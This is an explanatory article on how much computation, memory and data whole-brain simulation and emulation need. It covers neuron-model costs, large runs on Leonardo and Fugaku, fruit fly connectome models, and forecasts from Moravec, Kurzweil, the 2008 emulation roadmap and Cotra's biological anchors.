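Hackaday reports that Leonardo's GPU section is rated at 6 megawatts, as much power as 300,000 human brains use at 20 watts each. The largest run by Golosio and colleagues used 1,024 GPUs, about a thirteenth of that section. Their share of the rating is roughly 440 kilowatts, enough for 22,000 brains. The simulated network had less than 3% as many synapses as the round-number estimate for a human brain.

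Neither Lu and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues report how much power their runs used. The Digital Brain used about as many GPUs as Leonardo has, so 6 megawatts is a reasonable guess for its machine, though the chips are different. The simulation ran 65 times slower than real time, so at that power, one second of brain activity would take 65 seconds to simulate and use about 390 million joules, or about 20 million times the 20 joules that a brain uses.

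On the same assumption, a synaptic event in the Digital Brain uses about 2,300 nanojoules. A single RTX 4090 uses 74 nanojoules per event in the Potjans–Diesmann model. Some of the difference is due to the RTX 4090 being a newer card, but a large machine also uses power while its chips exchange spikes and wait for one another. Simulating an hour of activity in the Digital Brain would take almost three days and about 390 megawatt-hours of electricity, while a brain uses 20 watt-hours in an hour.

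## How much biological detail is needed and what it costs

The largest simulations use the simplest neuron models. Each of CerebroSim's 86 billion neurons has a single voltage. A model that includes a neuron's branches and ion channels can take a hundred thousand times as much arithmetic per neuron. Neuroscientists do not know how much of this detail a faithful copy of a brain would need, and estimates of the necessary computing power vary by a factor of up to 10¹⁵. Detailed models also depend on measurements that nobody has made, and faster computers cannot replace those measurements.

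### The cost of one neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4 to 40 floating-point operations per millisecond of biological time. The Hodgkin–Huxley model takes between a few hundred and well over a thousand, because it also calculates how ions flow through channels in the membrane:

C · dV/dt = I − G₁ · m³ · h · (V − E₁) − G₂ · n⁴ · (V − E₂) − G₃ · (V − E₃)

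C is the membrane capacitance and I is the input current. The next three terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each G is the highest conductance those channels can reach, and each E is the voltage at which their current stops. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channel gates are open. Each has its own equation, with rates that depend on the voltage, so the program must solve four linked equations instead of one. The model produces spikes without a separate rule, because when the voltage rises far enough, the sodium gates open and drive it higher, and then the potassium gates open and bring it down.

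This model still treats the neuron as a single point, but real neurons receive most of their input on long branches called dendrites, where the voltage varies from place to place. Modellers represent the branches by dividing the neuron into short compartments, each with its own voltage and gates. The current between neighbouring compartments is proportional to the difference in their voltages.

Modellers usually choose compartments short enough for the voltage to differ by only about 5% from one to the next, according to Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap to whole brain emulation for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Lengths of 100 to 200 micrometres are often short enough, but heavily branched neurons need compartments of 10 micrometres or less. A model with one compartment per synapse would have about 10,000 compartments per neuron.

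Each compartment takes roughly as much computation as a whole point neuron of the same type. The table uses the roadmap's figures of 13 operations for the Izhikevich model and 1,200 for a Hodgkin–Huxley compartment. The last column gives the total for 86 billion neurons.

| Neuron model | Operations per neuron per millisecond | Operations per biological second, whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 4–40 | 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ |
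| Izhikevich | 13 | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | 1,200 | 10¹⁷ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, 5 compartments | 6,000 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, 1,000 compartments | 1.2 million | 10²⁰ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, 10,000 compartments | 12 million | 10²¹ |

El Capitan's benchmark speed of 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations per second exceeds the first four totals for real-time simulation, but the last total is about 600 times that speed. Simulating 10,000 compartments per neuron, with four 4-byte variables in each, would also take 14 petabytes of memory, more than twice what El Capitan has, before counting synapses.

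A model that needs more computation is not always the better choice. The roadmap reproduces Eugene Izhikevich's comparison of how many features of real firing each model can imitate. The Izhikevich model managed 21 and the Hodgkin–Huxley model 19, although the Hodgkin–Huxley model needs about 90 times as much computation. However, a researcher studying what happens when a drug blocks sodium channels needs a model that contains sodium channels. The number of compartments a model needs is also open to debate. Zanichelli and colleagues write that some models use thousands, but that two to five may often be enough to capture how the dendrites and the cell body affect each other.

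The most detailed simulations model individual atoms. They typically cover less than a few microseconds, while an ion channel can take milliseconds to open. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such simulations to supply data for simpler neuron models, since simulating a whole brain atom by atom is unrealistic.

### A mouse cortex with branching neurons

In November 2025, Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation has about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). The cell properties and the connections between regions come from two Allen Institute databases, as Dueweke (2025) explains in the institute's announcement.

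In the simulation run on the supercomputer Fugaku, each neuron is a tree of hundreds of compartments. Anton Arkhipov, who led the work at the Allen Institute, told GeekWire that Fugaku took at most 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Detailed simulations are often thousands of times slower than real time. In 2006, for example, an IBM supercomputer simulated 22 million neurons with six compartments each, and according to the roadmap it took 5,942 seconds for each simulated second. Fugaku simulated fewer than half as many neurons, but each had many times more compartments, and it ran about 190 times faster.

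Fugaku needed nearly all of its nodes to simulate the mouse cortex. Feng and colleagues report 145,728 nodes, or about 62 neurons per node. CerebroSim simulated 4.7 million point neurons per node, although its nodes are much more powerful. RIKEN, which runs Fugaku, also reports a simulation of 86 billion neurons on it, about 9,600 times as many as in the mouse cortex.

The run provides a rough check on the table's estimates of computation per neuron. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.31 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the real-time factor of 32 applies to the same run, simulating each neuron took about 26 million operations per biological millisecond. That is at least 20 times the table's estimate for a neuron with up to 1,000 compartments. The difference probably comes from synapses, additional types of ion channel and shorter time steps.

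With the same number of operations per neuron, simulating the human brain's 86 billion neurons in real time would take 2 × 10²¹ operations per second. This is probably too high, because most of those neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with few branches. The 16 billion neurons of the cortex alone would need about 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second.

Arkhipov believes that a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. If the run time grew in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating each second of activity would take about six hours. Researchers could still use such a simulation to study brief events, but it would be too slow to simulate an hour of learning.

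### Estimates for a whole human brain

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail. For the three levels that participants in their workshop found most plausible, AI Impacts (2015) lists estimates of 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

The lowest of these estimates is for a spiking network. The middle one is for a model that adds the electrical behaviour of compartments and ion channels, and the highest is for a model that also tracks the chemicals involved in a cell's metabolism. Scaling up the mouse cortex run gives 4 × 10²⁰ to 2 × 10²¹ operations per second for a model with slightly less detail than the middle one, which supports the middle estimate to within about a factor of ten.

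A different question is how much computing power a machine needs to perform tasks as well as a brain, whether or not it works the same way. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimating this.

The mechanistic method estimates how many operations it would take to model the brain's cells well enough to reproduce its performance. Carlsmith finds a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. A round-number estimate of 3 × 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second, at 1 to 100 operations each, gives 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, which falls within that range.

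The functional method estimates the computing power needed for the whole brain by scaling up from a part whose work computers can already imitate, such as the retina. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because the retina may differ from other parts of the brain and nobody fully understands what the visual cortex does.

The limit method uses physics to set an upper bound. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least k · T · ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Converting this to a bound on FLOP/s requires assuming that each operation erases at least one bit. Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive but thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the bound.

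Carlsmith only briefly discusses the fourth method, which compares how much information brains and computers can move. Overall, he concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, with less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, warns that neuroscientists have reached no consensus and that the experts he consulted may have leaned towards lower figures.

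AI Impacts instead started from its estimate of the brain's traversed edges per second (TEPS). Supercomputers have a peak of about 500 FLOP/s for each TEPS they achieve. If the same ratio held for brains, a brain would perform between 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This is weak evidence, because the ratio reflects how engineers build computers. Doubling a machine's arithmetic units without changing its network would raise the estimate for the brain.

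| What the computer has to do | Estimated FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Perform tasks as well as a human brain | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Match the brain's TEPS, with a supercomputer's ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS | 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Emulate the brain as a spiking network | 10¹⁸ |
| Emulate its compartments and ion channels | 10²² |
| Emulate its metabolism as well | 10²⁵ |

The lower estimates are compatible with the higher ones because a program may be able to recognise a face with less computation than the brain uses, while an emulation has to follow the brain's method. Carlsmith also notes that sufficient hardware is useless without the right software, which may be very hard to create.

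### Two scenarios and the saving on synapses

Zanichelli and colleagues calculated the requirements for two kinds of emulation. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and each spike produces a current that rises and then fades. The more complex one uses Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with five compartments, and its synapses also change in strength over short periods.

In a common version of such a synapse, the Tsodyks–Markram model, each spike uses up part of a limited supply of resources, which then recovers. If x is the share of the supply that is available, τ the recovery time and Δ the time since the last spike, then:

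x(t + Δ) = 1 − (1 − x(t)) · e^(−Δ/τ)

Suppose a spike uses half of a full supply, and τ is 800 milliseconds. After 100 milliseconds the supply has recovered from 50% to 56%, so a second spike at that moment has only 56% of the effect of the first.

With this formula, an event-driven program can calculate the recovery in one step when the next spike arrives. At 3 spikes per second, the program makes 3 updates per biological second instead of 10,000.

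The saving for the whole simulation depends on how much of the work goes into synapses. If each update takes 10 operations, updating 10¹⁴ synapses in every step takes 10¹⁹ operations per biological second, while updating them only when spikes arrive takes 3 × 10¹⁵. Updating only on spikes therefore reduces the total more than a thousandfold with integrate-and-fire neurons, but only about twentyfold with five-compartment neurons, because the neurons themselves still need 5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

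Zanichelli and colleagues report a saving of several orders of magnitude even in their more complex scenario, which suggests that synapses make up a larger share of their total. They caution that the overhead of managing events could cancel much of that saving in dense, very active networks.

Neither scenario includes long-term plasticity, so the emulated brain could not form lasting memories. The estimates also leave out the computation needed to fit a model to measurements, which Zanichelli and colleagues say they cannot estimate reliably.

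### What current clusters could deliver

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a single modern GPU has enough computing power to simulate a fly brain, and that a mouse brain would probably need a relatively small cluster. For a human brain, they point to machines like Colossus, an AI cluster that xAI built with 100,000 H100 GPUs and planned to double. Those 100,000 GPUs have a theoretical peak of about 10²⁰ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which is 200 times what the five-compartment neurons need in real time and ten times the 10¹⁹ operations per second needed for time-driven synapses.

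This comparison is too favourable, because nearly all of that peak comes from matrix units. The ordinary arithmetic units of 100,000 H100s can do 6.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, and brain simulations use only a small part of that capacity. CerebroSim reached 1.1% of its nodes' peak, and the detailed mouse cortex simulation reached about 1.8% of what its nodes could achieve on the standard supercomputer benchmark. At 1% to 2% of its ordinary arithmetic capacity, Colossus would deliver around 10¹⁷ operations per second and run the five-compartment neurons about five times slower than real time.

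A better program might use more of the arithmetic units, since detailed neurons need more calculation for each number the GPU reads. Point neurons depend more on memory bandwidth, and 100,000 H100s have 15 to 90 times the bandwidth the round-number brain needs in real time. Their combined 8 petabytes of memory could also hold all the synapses. The remaining obstacle is communication, which Zanichelli and colleagues leave out of their estimates.

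An AI cluster has enough hardware to simulate a network of point neurons the size of the human brain, and may have enough to simulate one with a few compartments per neuron. Hundreds or thousands of compartments per neuron would still need more hardware than it has.

### What human-size networks lack

An emulation of a human brain would need a connectome, a map of that brain's wiring, so a brain-size network with random wiring is not an emulation, however fast it runs. Making a connectome is mainly an imaging problem. The images must be sharp enough to show the thinnest nerve fibres, which means recording points less than about 20 nanometres apart.

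*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) calculates that 200 electron microscopes of the fastest design considered, costing $100 million, could image a mouse brain in about eight months. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so the same microscopes would need nearly 1,700 years. The raw images would fill about 206 exabytes, or 206 million terabytes, which would have cost $2.3 billion to store at 2023 prices. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a compression method that shrinks such images up to 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace.

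Software then has to trace each neuron through the images, and people have to correct its mistakes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this work takes about 40 hours and costs $400 for one large neuron from a mouse's cortex. At that price, checking the 16 billion neurons of a human cortex would cost $6.4 trillion. They describe an AI system, PATHFINDER, that reportedly makes the checking 84 times faster on high-quality images. If the cost fell by the same factor, it would still be about $76 billion.

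#### Parameters, plasticity and neuromodulators

A connectome does not specify how strongly each synapse acts or how each neuron responds to its input. Electron microscope images show little of the molecules that determine these properties, such as the receptors at a synapse. However, the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength in part of the mouse cortex, so researchers may be able to infer some parameters from structure.

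Other parameters have to come from recordings. A simulator can adjust them step by step until the model's activity matches the recorded activity, much as engineers train an AI model. GPUs help with this, but different sets of parameters can produce similar activity, so a match does not show which set is right. Experiments that switch individual neurons on or off can narrow the choice. No method yet records the individual spikes of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

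Human-size networks also lack long-term plasticity and neuromodulators, which are chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how groups of neurons respond, for example during sleep or stress. The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku leaves out both. Arkhipov told GeekWire that much better models would need far more data, but said researchers could already use the existing simulation to test hypotheses about the missing parts.

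#### A body

Brains receive constant input from the body and control its movements. Simulating a body takes little computation compared with simulating a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a complete human body with about 600 muscles would take on the order of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and they did not expect it to be a major bottleneck.

It is less clear how closely the body must match the original, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe arguments on both sides. A person's movements depend on the weight and length of their limbs, and hormones affect their mood, so a generic body might disrupt learned skills and temperament. But people who lose a limb or receive an artificial inner ear keep their memories and personality, which suggests that a simpler body would be enough if the emulated brain could adapt to it. Adapting would require plasticity, which current human-size networks do not have.

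### What the fruit fly's wiring adds

The fruit fly shows how much a simple model can do once the wiring is known. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of an adult fly's brain with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. According to Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario*, the model has only four parts: the map of connections, a weight for each connection given by its number of synapses, a label for each neuron as excitatory or inhibitory, and the leaky integrate-and-fire equation.

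Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes the main result. When the researchers activated its sugar-sensing or water-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which neurons respond to tastes and are needed for the fly to start feeding. Futurism puts the model's accuracy at 95% and Cuarto Poder at 91%, but neither explains how the researchers measured it.

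A network with random wiring cannot make such predictions, because none of its neurons corresponds to a particular neuron in an animal. The result is also evidence that some behaviour depends more on wiring than on the details of each cell. However, feeding and grooming are largely inborn, so the model is much weaker evidence about behaviour that depends on learning or on the animal's internal state.

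In 2026, Shiu's company, Eon Systems, connected the model to a virtual body that walks, grooms and drinks. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that the connection to the body was the new part and that the company had not released its code. The brain scan did not include the neurons that control the muscles, so the program translates brain signals into movement patterns from the body model. The virtual fly has no plasticity and cannot form long-term memories.

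In 2026, the Janelia research campus and Google released a newer connectome that includes the fly's nerve cord and motor neurons. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a hobby project that simulates all 166,700 neurons in this connectome with the parameters from Shiu's model. The 25.6 million connections would need only about 300 megabytes at 12 bytes each. On a gaming graphics card, an RTX 3070 Ti, GeNN simulates 20 milliseconds of activity in about 14 milliseconds, a real-time factor of 0.7. The same PC's CPU takes about 85 milliseconds. A webcam supplies the fly's vision, and the motor neurons drive a small walking machine. Motion sensors on the machine send signals about balance and leg position back to the neurons.

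Many other projects used the same connectome for demonstrations, including a fly that plays the video game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, stresses that nobody has uploaded a fly and finds that most of the projects with public code do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly makes little use of its visual input and can play only the one music track its creator trained it on.

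A home computer can run a fly's entire nervous system faster than real time, so computing power no longer limits these models. The uncertain parts are synapse strengths, differences between individual neurons, and the effects of neuromodulators and learning. Researchers can add these one at a time and check whether each improves the model's predictions about real flies. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend taking this approach with small animals before spending large sums on mammals.

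ZAPBench is an existing test of this kind for larval zebrafish. A model receives 10 seconds of recorded brain activity and must predict the next 30 seconds for more than 70,000 neurons. A proposed alternative would count a virtual animal as a success if observers could not distinguish its behaviour from a real animal's. A model could pass that test even if its internal activity were very different from the real animal's, so passing would be weaker evidence of an emulation.

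### Whether size matters in itself

Markus Diesmann thinks large networks behave differently in kind from small ones. The macaque simulations give his view some support, since their activity became more realistic with stronger connections between areas, and a model of a single patch cannot show how areas influence one another.

This is a reason to simulate many connected areas, but it does not show that a model needs billions of neurons. In the Digital Brain, size made little difference to the signals, at least at the coarse resolution of a brain scan. A stronger test would be to run the same model at several sizes, keep the number of synapses per neuron constant, and look for activity that appears only above a certain size.

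Thomas Nowotny doubts that making a simulation larger brings it closer to a real brain. Tangermann quotes him as saying that "we can't actually build brains". Arkhipov presents the mouse cortex simulation as proof of technical feasibility, but he told GeekWire that a model can run on a supercomputer and still have gaps or errors.

Diesmann and Nowotny can both be right, because they are talking about different goals. A network with statistical wiring may be enough to study how activity spreads through a cortex, and a larger machine is useful for that now. Such a network could not reproduce a particular person's memories at any size, because it does not include the connections that hold them.

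## Forecasts of brain-scale computation

For decades, forecasters have used the brain's computing power to predict when machines will match human intelligence. Most of them have relied on the hardware-parity argument, which has three premises:

1. A human brain performs X operations per second.
2. Computers will reach X operations per second, at an affordable price, in year Y.
3. Machines with human-like abilities will follow soon after.

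Estimates of the computing power needed range from 10¹³ FLOP/s for matching the brain's performance to 10²⁵ FLOP/s for emulating its metabolism. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's 2008 roadmap, computing power per dollar rose tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years. At that rate, a tenfold error in the estimate moves the forecast date by only about five years, but Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for performance alone leaves the date uncertain by 15 to 26 years.

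The year Y also depends on the budget. At the same growth rates, a $1,000 computer reaches any given speed 22 to 38 years later than a $1 billion project, which costs a million times as much. The argument is also based only on operation counts, although memory and communication limit large brain simulations.

The third premise is the weakest, because a fast computer does nothing without a program. Researchers can try to get one by copying the brain or by training a program that works differently, and so far training has gone much better.

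### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The retina detects about a million edges and movements, ten times per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 10⁶ × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

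Moravec, a roboticist, checked this estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, about a thirtieth of the estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The comparison is weak support for the estimate because nobody had measured that share.

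Moravec's estimate is for efficient programs that do the same job as groups of about a thousand neurons. It allows 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he acknowledged is probably too few to simulate a real one.

Moravec expected computers this powerful to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. The forecast was close for arithmetic. The RTX 4090 went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600. Each of its 16,384 arithmetic units can do two operations per cycle at about 2.5 GHz, or roughly 8 × 10¹³ operations per second across the whole chip. The forecast was far off for memory. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, or 100 terabytes, and assumed memory would keep pace with speed, as it had until then. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, about 1/4,000 of that.

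Several of Moravec's other expectations held up well. He argued that AI improves as fast as researchers get faster computers, and that learning would become more important than hand-written rules. He also described training programs on large computers with large amounts of data and copying the results to many cheaper machines, much as AI companies now do. But he did not foresee that AI companies would buy clusters of 100,000 GPUs. He thought AI would have to wait for cheap hardware because nobody would dedicate a $20 million supercomputer to imitating a human.

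In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) compared estimates of the brain's processing power with hardware trends and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century, or by about 2033.

### Kurzweil's dates

The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that matching the brain would take a hundred times more computation than Moravec had estimated. The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005) quotes his estimate that 10¹⁶ calculations per second would be functionally equivalent to all regions of the brain, and that $1,000 would buy this by around 2020. He also expected effective models of most of the brain within two decades. A list of his forecasts in Computerwoche, a German computing magazine, includes the prediction that computers would be able to simulate the entire brain by 2025.

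| Forecast | Date | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second | about 2020 | Not reached |
| Computers can simulate an entire human brain | 2025 | Reached for networks of brain size, not for emulation |
| Effective models of most of the brain | about 2025 | Not reached |
| A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Passed in a five-minute version |
| Singularity | 2045 | Still ahead |

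An H100 GPU costs far more than $1,000, and even its matrix units perform only about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The K computer reached 10¹⁶ operations per second in 2011, but its 2019 cortex simulation ran far slower than real time.

In the Turing test, a judge chats with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a five-minute version in 2025, and judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Longer tests with expert judges are harder to pass.

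Kurzweil uses "singularity" for a period of technological change so fast that it transforms human life. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs his argument that the singularity will come in 2045. By this argument, in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world would spend $10¹² a year on computing. One year's production would then provide 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all living human brains. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, so a year's production would be a billion times as powerful as all those brains.

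Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in about 13 years would require computing power per dollar to grow roughly fivefold every year, but at the roadmap's rates it grows 1.4- to 1.9-fold. AI Impacts also questions the billionfold threshold, since it is unclear why a profound disruption would have to come so long after machines had equalled all human brains.

Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, because brain scanning and modelling were improving exponentially. AI Impacts points out that he never compared the speed of this progress with that of hardware. Neuroscience has since advanced much more slowly than hardware, and the AI systems that can now hold a human-like conversation draw little on models of brain regions.

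In a later interview with Science Friday, Kurzweil put the requirement at about a trillion calculations per second and kept the date of 2029. He was describing a chart of what a fixed amount of money buys, so he may have meant a trillion per dollar. If so, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁵ calculations per second, a tenth of the requirement he gave in 2005. His original hardware forecast no longer supports the 2029 date, but the lower requirement makes that date easier to keep.

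### Dates by level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom were more careful in their roadmap, giving a separate date for each level of biological detail. The last column of the table is a new estimate based on how fast the top supercomputers improved between 2008 and 2024.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Ordinary computers, $1 million | Supercomputers | Supercomputers at the 2008–2024 pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
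| Spiking network | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 | reached in 2022 |
| Compartments and ion channels | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 | 2044 |
| Metabolism | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 | 2059 |

The roadmap also labels its supercomputer dates "$1 million", but they appear to start from Roadrunner, which did 10¹⁵ operations per second in 2008 and cost about $100 million. They make more sense as dates for the world's fastest computer. On that reading, the forecast was somewhat optimistic. The American supercomputer Frontier reached 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2022, three years later than forecast. Between Roadrunner and El Capitan, top speed rose tenfold about every five years, not every 3.7 years as forecast.

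Ordinary computers did much better than the roadmap forecast. The roadmap's trend implies that $1 million would buy slightly less than 10¹⁵ operations per second in 2022. The same money would have bought about 600 RTX 4090s, with a combined peak of 5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, although a working system also needs other parts. In a footnote, Sandberg and Bostrom had anticipated a gain of several orders of magnitude if emulations could run on GPUs.

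The memory forecast, by contrast, was too optimistic. The roadmap predicted that $1 million would buy 8,000 terabytes by 2019, enough for 10¹⁵ synapses at 8 bytes each. El Capitan cost hundreds of millions of dollars and has 5,400 terabytes. The Future of Humanity Institute considered processing speed a more serious problem than storage. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite for mammals.

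The roadmap concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century, and emulation of simple mammals one to two decades earlier, if modeling compartments and ion channels captures enough detail. Even on the slower trend, supercomputers would reach the necessary speed in 2044. The fastest computers passed the threshold for a spiking network in 2022, but no one has emulated a mammal since, because researchers still lack the measurements to build an emulation.

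### Forecasts of simulation and emulation since 2019

*Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* (2019) describes the K computer's cortex run and estimates that simulating a full human cortex and cerebellum together would take more than four times the resources. It predicts that supercomputers of the 2020s would be about 100 times as powerful as K and should be able to run realistic spiking simulations of the whole brain. CerebroSim's simulation of 86 billion neurons supports the forecast on size, but Feng and colleagues have not shown that their network behaves much like a real brain.

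*Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends in related fields* (2025) makes a stricter forecast. It was written by Jun Igarashi of RIKEN, who also co-wrote the study of the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku, according to GeekWire. Igarashi examined trends in supercomputing, cell-type classification, connection mapping and the recording of neural activity. These trends suggest that a whole mouse brain could be simulated around 2034, a marmoset brain around 2044 and a human brain probably later than that.

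Neither CerebroSim nor the mouse cortex simulation contradicts Igarashi's dates, which are for simulation at the cellular level and so depend on measurements of the brain's cells and connections. CerebroSim ran about two decades before the date Igarashi gave for the human brain, but it uses point neurons and statistical wiring. The mouse cortex simulation is more detailed and comes closer to what Igarashi meant, but it covers only 9 million of the roughly 70 million neurons in a mouse's brain and has no synapse-by-synapse map of one animal.

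Neuroscientists expect emulation to take longer still. A 2025 survey, *What are memories made of?*, asked them by which year someone would have emulated at least one worm, mouse and human. These are the median answers:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (a small worm) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

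Participants chose from a list of years with large gaps after 2095, so the human dates are only approximate. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers published a map of their connections in 1986. Even with 10,000 compartments per neuron, a real-time simulation would take about 4 × 10¹² operations per second, or 5% of an RTX 4090's peak. The typical respondent still gave 2045 as the date for the worm, so computing power can't be the main obstacle.

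The missing data are mostly about how neurons behave. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that neural recording capacity, counting both the number of neurons and the sampling rate, has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, while the fastest supercomputer became about 1,700 times faster between 2008 and 2024. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so a modest increase in funding could speed up the work considerably.

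Mapping a human connectome adds a separate delay. According to figures from Collins and colleagues, imaging a human brain in ten years would take about 33,000 of the fastest electron microscopes, at a cost of $17 billion. They expect computers to be able to handle the images within the next several decades, but consider tracing the neurons an even larger bottleneck than imaging.

AI may shorten that work. Collins and colleagues describe RoboEM, a program that corrects tracing errors about as accurately as human annotators at an estimated 1/400 of the cost. Extrapolations from past trends could therefore overestimate how long mapping will take. However, the worm models lack recordings of living neurons, which better tracing would not supply.

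### Biological anchors

AI forecasters can use the brain as a reference point without knowing when anyone will emulate one. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy used the brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated the computing power needed to run a human-level program. Training such a program takes far more computation because it has to process huge numbers of examples before it is useful.

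According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Cotra started from several "biological anchors", or ways of measuring the computation that produced human intelligence. She gave each a weight and reserved 10% of the total for the possibility that all of them were too low.

| Anchor | Median training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
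| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The lifetime anchor counts the operations a brain performs by the age of 32, or in about 10⁹ seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that comes to 10²⁴ operations. Cotra used a much higher median, partly because human designs are usually less efficient than natural ones. The higher median was reasonable, since Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train and was not close to transformative.

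The evolution anchor estimates the total computation performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons evolved. It assumes that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm.

The neural network anchors, which have most of the weight, multiply three quantities:

Training computation = F × H × D

F is the number of operations the model performs in a subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much data as a human does in one second. Cotra assumed F would be about the same as for a brain. D is the number of training examples, which grows with the size of the model. H, the horizon length, is how many subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. Feedback comes almost at once when the task is guessing the next word, but may take years when the task is running a company. Short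 horizons are up to about 17 minutes, medium ones up to 12 days and long ones up to 32 years. The genome anchor also uses a long horizon, but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

Cotra then estimated when someone could afford the training. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that spending would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. The model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030 and 47% before 2050. Cotra chose 2050 as her median estimate and moved it to 2040 two years later.

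#### Objections and replies

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that we can learn very little about AI from such comparisons, because a brain and a program may use computation so differently that we can hardly infer the needs of one from those of the other. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, he also expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant, much as an estimate of the power needed for flight would not have let engineers build a modern aeroplane in 1900.

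The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, since computers would then eventually reach any threshold, however strange. He also noted that she had based her forecast of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper about image recognition.

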